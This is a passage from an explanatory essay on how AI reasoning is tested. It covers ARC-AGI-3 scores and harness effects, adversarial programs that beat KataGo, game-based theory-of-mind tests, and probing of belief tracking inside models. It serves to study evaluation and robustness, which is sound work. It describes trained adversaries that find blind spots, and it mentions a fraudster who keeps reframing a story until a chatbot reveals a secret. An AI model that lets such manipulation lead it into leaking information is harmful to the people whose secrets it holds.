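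| Model | When reported (2026) | ARC Prize's harness | Developer's settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's settings preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense old material when the record gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with these settings even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would therefore greatly exaggerate the improvement between the models.

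The latest scores are higher still. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special set-up. The winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. On ARC-AGI-2, the best competitor scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

### General progress or adaptation to each test

If models have become better at reasoning in general, their success on one ARC test should carry over to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both older tests but 7.8% on the new games. People who believe in general progress can attribute part of the drop to severe scoring and to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after each move. The games also require exploration and memory, which the older grid puzzles hardly test.

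Results on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, are harder to reconcile with this view. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his benchmark cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

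Anyone who thinks models adapted to each test has to explain their high scores on secret games unlike the public ones. ARC Prize found that Astra, with OpenAI's settings, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Developers couldn't have copied the secret games, but they have known the format since March and could have generated many similar games for practice. To explain the scores, that practice would have to produce a fairly broad ability to work out unfamiliar rules, at least in games of this kind.

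The two readings then differ mainly over how widely that ability applies. The best evidence would be a first-try score on a new kind of test, designed after the model finished training. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test for the models available in March 2026, and they did very badly. It was no longer new when Astra took it, because the format had been public for months. ARC Prize considers Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. The games in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike many situations outside the test.

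### Go programs retrained on their defeats

KataGo plays Go far better than any person, but researchers trained an opponent that beat a 2022 version of it in 97% of games. Amateurs can easily beat this opponent, which won by setting up a particular pattern of stones that KataGo misjudged.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to add positions with the losing pattern to its training. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo and an opponent in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often opponents beat the defended programs:

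| Defence | The original opponent | A newly trained opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on known losing positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent at most | 81% |
| A different kind of network | 2.5% | 78% |

Training the new opponents took relatively little computation. The one that won 92% of its games took 8% of the computation that went into the defence, and the one that won 81% took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the original pattern, but Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind.

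The defences did help. The opponent that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the program searched eight times as much before each move. But another opponent still won 42% of its games against the same program, even when the program searched 128 times as much.

The nine rounds resemble the experiment with outside critics, except that a trained opponent looks for the failures. In each round, the program learned to beat the opponent it trained against, and it still beat the earlier ones. But the last opponent could beat every version of the program. Human players find the variations about equally easy to defend against, which suggests that the program learned each one separately and missed what they have in common.

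Like ExploreToM's scores, these win rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't measure how often KataGo makes such mistakes in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, since defending against any fixed attack took little compute.

### What carries over to social reasoning

KataGo had a clear signal of success and many examples of the losing pattern, but it still didn't learn a general defence that amateurs grasp quickly. If a developer retrains a language model on stories about transparent containers, success on new stories of the same kind is therefore not enough to show that the problem is fixed, and somebody needs to search for new failures. The comparison is limited because KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, whereas a language model has read a great deal about glass, eyesight and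 people, so it has more to draw on when a story changes.

The rapid rise in ARC scores depended on answers that a program can check. A developer could use the same method for questions about where Sally will look, since ExploreToM already generates such stories with their answers. The method would not work for questions about tactless remarks, because no program can reliably mark the answers. Scores on false-belief questions may therefore rise much faster than a model's understanding of embarrassment or loyalty. Experiments with retraining on social scenarios give some reason to expect this, since the gains were largest on the benchmarks that supplied the training data.

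Harnesses can affect scores on social tests too. If the harness discards the model's reasoning after each turn of a long conversation, the model may lose track of who knows what, even though it worked this out earlier. A low score would then partly reflect the harness.

Checking a model's written reasoning would be harder for the Sally-Anne story than in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Each of their problems has exactly one correct sequence of strings, so they could tell when a model reached the right answer by the wrong steps. In the Sally-Anne story, a model can legitimately reach "basket" by using either a folk theory or simulation.

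Searching for an opponent's weaknesses is part of Go but rare in everyday conversation. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice about a friend are not trying to mislead it about what the friend knows. But a fraudster who wants it to reveal a secret may try to mislead it, and can keep changing the story until something works. The win rates of newly trained Go opponents are a better guide to how a chatbot would handle a fraudster than average scores on a fixed set of stories.

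## What interactive tests and inspection of model internals add

A chatbot that can answer a benchmark question about what a fraudster knows or wants might still reveal a secret to him in conversation, where nobody prompts it to consider those things. Some researchers therefore test whether models act on what they infer about people. Others look inside models to find out how they reach their answers.

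### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" because they measure only whether a model can predict what others will do or describe what they think, which the paper calls literal theory of mind. The benchmarks don't measure functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume, as we usually do with people, that a language model able to predict a partner's behaviour will use the prediction.

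The simplest example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who makes the same move 100 times in a row. If that move is rock, a sensible player will soon play paper every time. Several open models instead chose the three moves about equally often, although they predicted the opponent's next move almost perfectly. In game theory, an equal mix is the safe way to play because no opponent can exploit it, but against someone who always plays rock, it wins no more often than it loses.

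To measure literal theory of mind, the researchers counted how many of the opponent's moves a model predicted correctly. For functional theory of mind, they used regret, the reward a player misses by not making the best reply:

regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the player's reward in round t, and r\*ₜ is the reward that the best possible player would have received. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a player who chooses each move equally often averages 0, while a player who always chooses paper earns 1 every round, so the first player's regret averages 1 per round.

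The researchers also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who always plays the best reply to the model's predictions. A wrong prediction makes this player tie or lose, which adds 1 or 2 points of regret, or 1.5 on average. Llama-2-70B predicted 96.8% of moves correctly, so if it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been only 3.2% × 1.5 = 0.048 per round.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
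| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

The learning program starts without knowing the rewards and learns by trial and error which move is rewarded. Llama-2-70B predicted nearly as well as the program but played barely better than random.

### When the model already knows the partner's move

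Riemer and colleagues added two games. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The researchers then gave Llama-3-70B more and more help. The table shows its regret per round against partners who always make the same move. The games have different rewards, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

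| Player | Rock, paper, scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.213 | 2.475 | 0.892 |
| Llama-3-70B, knowing the partner's next move | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| The same, with a reminder to maximise its reward | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| Simple learning program | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |

Riemer and colleagues count these results as further evidence of weak functional theory of mind. But a player who already knows that the opponent will play rock doesn't need theory of mind to choose paper. Llama-3-70B only had to find the best reply in a table of rewards, and it seems to have had trouble doing this in a long prompt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its regret fell from 0.767 to 0.206 when the researchers left out the record of earlier rounds, and to 0.241 when they left out the rewards instead.

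Regret therefore also measures auxiliary demands, so a high regret is as ambiguous as a wrong answer to a false-belief story.

A reasoning model showed the reverse pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, played better than its own predictions would have allowed:

| Game and partner | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret | Learning program's regret |
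| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock, paper, scissors; same move every time | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Rock, paper, scissors; tit-for-tat | 38.6% | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.224 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma; same move every time | 83.1% | 0.360 | 0.121 | 0.086 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma; tit-for-tat | 88.9% | 0.945 | 4.789 | 0.248 |

Riemer and colleagues find it puzzling that the model could win without predicting well, and they wonder whether training for reasoning weakens prediction. The way they asked for the prediction may also have mattered. Mixtral's accuracy in rock, paper, scissors fell from 96.7% to 59.6% when they changed the question's format, so a low literal score can also be misleading.

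A tit-for-tat partner responds to the other player's previous move. The reasoning model did very badly against such partners in two of the three games but very well in the third, the Battle of the Sexes. So good play against one kind of partner did not reliably predict good play against another.

Riemer and colleagues accept that further training would easily solve games this simple, but they argue that a deployed model has to adapt during the conversation because developers don't usually retrain a model for each user. They also accept that literal theory of mind is enough when people want only a forecast and will make the decision themselves.

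### Choosing the same word without talking

The models in those experiments are now old. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, some from 2026, in a game called EAST. Two players each get a profession and the same four words, in random order. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. To do so, they need a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both of them.

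In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The expected word depends on what the players know:

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It suits both professions |
| The tailor knows the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can't take the tailor's profession into account, and the tailor knows this |
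| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It has nothing to do with either profession |

Both players learned from the prompt who knew what. Each model played 90 games against a copy of itself, one for each combination of ten scenarios, three states of knowledge and three prompts. The models had to answer immediately under one prompt, reason step by step under another, and reason about what the other player knew and would do under the third.

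Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game where at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models succeeded in about 20% to 30% of games. The informed player usually caused the failure. A tailor, for example, would choose "fabric" or "stitches" even though the surgeon didn't know the other player was a tailor.

When neither player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the last prompt and almost never with the other two. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly without the last prompt. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16, or about 6%, so the weaker models often did better than chance. The models' success rates are rough, because each combination of model, prompt and state of knowledge was tested in only ten games.

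Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, can handle the task. They base this on one frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other models tested were a smaller Gemini and open models with at most 31 billion weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also generated the scenarios, so the word associations it had to guess were partly its own.

The expected words are also open to dispute. "Stitches" goes with both "scalpel" and "fabric", so players who know nothing about each other could reasonably see it as the centre of the list. If two copies of a model both choose it, they win the game as the prompt describes it, but Rocca and colleagues count the match as accidental. Their scoring therefore relies on an answer key, which the game does not need. A human baseline would help, because a Schelling point depends on what stands out to people. Rocca and colleagues recommend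 measuring one but have not yet done so.

They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the written reasoning behind the failures. In many cases, it judged that the players had correctly tracked what both of them knew but still failed to choose the same word. If the grading is right, some of these failures happened when the players had to turn a correct inference into a choice, as Riemer and colleagues would expect.

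### Acting in a simulated household

Rocca's players make a single choice, while models in EnactToM's simulated household have to move around, handle objects and decide what to tell partners who don't have their private information.

Juneja and colleagues describe a task in which three agents must put a picture frame on the right cabinet. Only one agent knows which cabinet is right, and each may send one message. The agent who knows spends 15 turns on other jobs. Meanwhile, a second agent guesses the wrong cabinet and sends the third there with the frame. By the time the first agent shares what it knows, the episode is nearly over and the third agent has no messages left.

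The benchmark gives each model two scores. The functional score depends only on whether the objects end up as they should. For the literal score, each agent answers questions at the end about what the others know. The table shows both scores as percentages, averaged over three attempts at each task:

| Model | Standard half: functional | Standard half: literal | Hard half: functional | Hard half: literal |
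| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that on the hard half, no model completed any task in all three attempts, although the literal scores averaged 45%. They conclude that models can often say what their partners know but can't reliably use this information.

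The standard half gives this conclusion much less support. Both Gemini models were better at completing the tasks than at answering the questions, and GPT-5.4 scored the same on both. Task selection also widens the gap. The researchers accepted a task only if a target model failed it when information was private, which lowers the functional scores, but they did not select the belief questions for difficulty in the same way.

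The score of zero for three successes in a row adds little information beyond the average success rates. The published percentages and error margins imply that the researchers used 40 tasks from each half, with 120 attempts per model on each half. On the hard half, Gemini-Pro succeeded in eight attempts, each on a different task. If every attempt had a 6.7% chance of success, three successes in a row would happen about once in 3,300 tasks.

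The two scores may not measure the same knowledge. A model answers the questions after the episode, when it can look back on everything that happened, but it has to decide whom to inform during the task. A question may also be about a fact that the task didn't depend on. In one failure the researchers describe, an agent opened a fridge, as the goal required, but never told the others. The belief question was about whether a partner knew that the fridge was open, but the partner's knowledge didn't affect whether it was open.

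The researchers inspected 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination, such as withholding information or asking a partner to act in a room it couldn't enter. One of their categories includes revealing private goals too early. For example, an agent told its partners in its first message that it needed the fridge closed, though the shared goal was to leave it open. This may be bad strategy, but a model trained to be honest might do it even if it understands how its partners will react.

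EnactToM limits how deeply knowledge is nested, on the belief that deeper levels are hard even for people, but nobody has published human scores on it.

### Partners that nobody has tested

Interactive tests remove some weaknesses of written stories. The model takes part in the situation instead of reading about it, and many actions can lead to success. A model that recognises the Sally-Anne plot gains little if its partner does something unexpected in the next turn. The tester can also see whether a correct inference leads to a good decision.

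But an interactive test can include only a limited number of partners, just as a benchmark can include only a limited number of stories. Suppose an opponent in rock, paper, scissors bases each move only on the previous round. There are nine possible previous rounds and three possible replies to each, so the opponent could follow any of 3⁹ = 19,683 strategies. An opponent who looks back two rounds could follow any of 3⁸¹, or about 4 × 10³⁸. Riemer and colleagues used the three simplest opponents, who always make the same move, and some tit-for-tat partners.

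They suggest judging a game by how many points a player loses on average when it treats one partner as if it were another. For the three simplest opponents, the average loss is 1 point per round. Two opponents drawn at random are the same a third of the time, so the player loses nothing, and otherwise it loses 1.5 points on average. Judging games this way rules out those in which a player can do well without adapting. It can't show how a model will respond to a partner outside the chosen set, such as an opponent who plays rock for 50 rounds and then switches to scissors.

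EnactToM can keep producing tasks as models improve, and each task in the final benchmark cost about $10. But its agents work in household scenes, mostly in groups of two or three, and the scenes don't include people who are tired, embarrassed or lying about a colleague.

### How researchers look for a belief inside a model

If testers knew how a model reaches its answers, they could narrow down what it will do with unfamiliar partners and stories. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this in three open models with 14, 70 and 405 billion weights in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two people in a restaurant each fill a container. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person has no belief about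 it.

A language model represents each token of the text as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Each of the model's many layers adds something to every vector. Part of what each layer adds comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the final token's vector determines which word the model is most likely to produce next.

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify a character's beliefs from these vectors. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), cited by Prakash and colleagues, could identify the beliefs of different characters this way. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but the model might not use it. Researchers therefore also change the vectors and check whether the model's answer changes. When Zhu and colleagues changed them, the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions changed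 substantially.

Prakash and colleagues go further and predict exactly how the answer should change. They run the model on two stories, copy a vector from one run into the other and let the model continue. Take this pair, with the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?":

| Story | Order of events | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee | coffee |
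| Comparison | Carla fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water | tea |

The researchers replace the vector of the last token in the original run with the one from the comparison run. If this vector already contains the answer, the model should now say "tea". But it might contain only the position of the correct drink, which is "first" in the comparison story. The model would then look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

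Llama-3-70B gave both results, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the vector at any layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently answered with the equivalent of "beer". When they replaced it after layer 56, the model answered with the equivalent of "tea" in all 80 pairs. It therefore seems to locate the answer before retrieving it. The "beer" result is especially convincing evidence, because it is hard to see why else the model would produce a word that is wrong for both stories.

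From a series of such experiments, Prakash and colleagues reconstruct the whole process:

1. The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It stores the labels for Bob and the bottle with the word "beer", next to the label for beer itself.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it carries copies of their labels to the end of the prompt and finds the drink stored with matching labels.
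4. It retrieves that drink's label and uses it to retrieve the word "beer".

The researchers call this pattern a lookback. The model places one copy of a label with information it may need later and another copy where it will need that information. Attention then matches the two copies.

Another lookback handles what characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer about what he thinks is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The researchers tried to produce this change by replacing vectors. Replacing those of the added sentence worked between layers 10 and 23, and replacing those of the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only replacing both worked. We would expect this if the model matches a label in the sentence with a copy in the question, since replacing only one would break the match. Prakash and colleagues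 couldn't tell exactly what the model retrieves in this step, because their stories have only two characters.

### A lookup that doesn't require a false belief

The experiments are good evidence that the models had not simply memorised these stories. The process uses positions rather than particular names or drinks, and the researchers call it a systematic solution to belief tracking. They drew on lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents.

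But in the restaurant stories, a character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, so nobody holds a false belief. When the question is what Bob believes is in his own bottle, a model can answer correctly by looking up what he put there. Prakash and colleagues connect the process to the way models keep track of which properties belong to which objects, an ability with uses far beyond social reasoning.

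Applied to the Sally-Anne story, the same lookback would presumably connect Sally and the marble with the basket and give the right answer. This amounts to the rule "name where Sally put it", which fails if she stays and watches Anne move the marble. The model would then need the other lookback to take Anne's action into account. In the restaurant stories, a sentence states who can observe whom, and the prompt explains that people form beliefs only about what they do or can observe. These experiments therefore don't test whether a model can work out for itself what a character can see, which was GPT-4's difficulty with transparent containers.

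The researchers also examined only models that scored above 80%, and only on stories those models got right. This excluded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered 72% of the questions correctly when the stories said nothing about who could observe whom, but only 31% when the stories included that information. It may use a faulty version of the process the examined models use, or a completely different one. The findings begin to address computation-matching, but a full comparison would also require knowing how people do the task.

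### Whether a known mechanism could replace wide coverage

If researchers knew how a model tracks beliefs, they might be able to predict its answers to stories that nobody has tested. To do so, they would have to know that the mechanism gives the right answer whenever it operates and that it operates in the untested story.

The second is hard to establish because a model may solve similar problems in different ways, just as people remember the answers to some multiplication problems and calculate others. For example, a model could use lookbacks for a short story about a restaurant but follow a familiar plot for a story about a marble.

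Dividing the cases in use into those where the mechanism operates and those where it doesn't gives a limit on the error rate:

error rate in use ≤ error rate where the mechanism operates + share of cases where it doesn't operate

Even if the first term is zero, researchers still have to estimate the second from a finite number of cases. If they drew 80 stories at random from those that come up in use and found the mechanism operating in every one, it could still be missing in up to 3.7% of cases, by the same calculation as for a run of correct answers. Prakash and colleagues' 80 pairs don't support even this limit for ordinary use, because they came from a few templates.

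They report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM's stories and in the other two models they examined. This makes it more plausible that the mechanism is common, but BigToM is also a finite set of stories. A distribution shift could make a model stop using the mechanism, just as it could make the model answer incorrectly.

Knowing the mechanism still helps testers decide which stories to use. If Bob fills the bottle with beer, empties it and refills it with cider, both drinks are linked to the same person and container, so the lookup alone isn't enough for the model to choose the later one. Stories with three characters, or in which Bob sees Carla in a mirror, would also go beyond what Prakash and colleagues established. A tester who knew only the model's score would have less reason to pick these cases.

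Internal evidence could also help with the dispute over retraining. Researchers could look for lookbacks in a model before and after training it on Hi-ToM, where a shortcut based on who left first is enough to answer most of the deep questions. They could then replace the vectors that represent the later names in a question. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the model probably doesn't use those names. This check might reveal a shortcut even in a model that answers every question correctly.

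Researchers may also be able to check whether a mechanism is operating even if they disagree about the right answer. This would help with stories like the one about the curtains, where competent readers may disagree about what the speaker knew. But researchers would first have to find the mechanism in less disputed cases and show that they can recognise it reliably in new ones.

In practice, outsiders can run such experiments only on models whose weights are public, such as Llama and Qwen. The method also needs pairs of stories that differ in one controlled detail. Prakash and colleagues wrote their own partly because changing one detail of an existing story can make the rest incoherent. In one BigToM story, someone causes a flood by opening a gate, so the flood no longer makes sense if the gate stays closed. Matched pairs of long conversations or of EnactToM's household tasks would be even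 harder to make, because changing one message can change everything the partners do afterwards.
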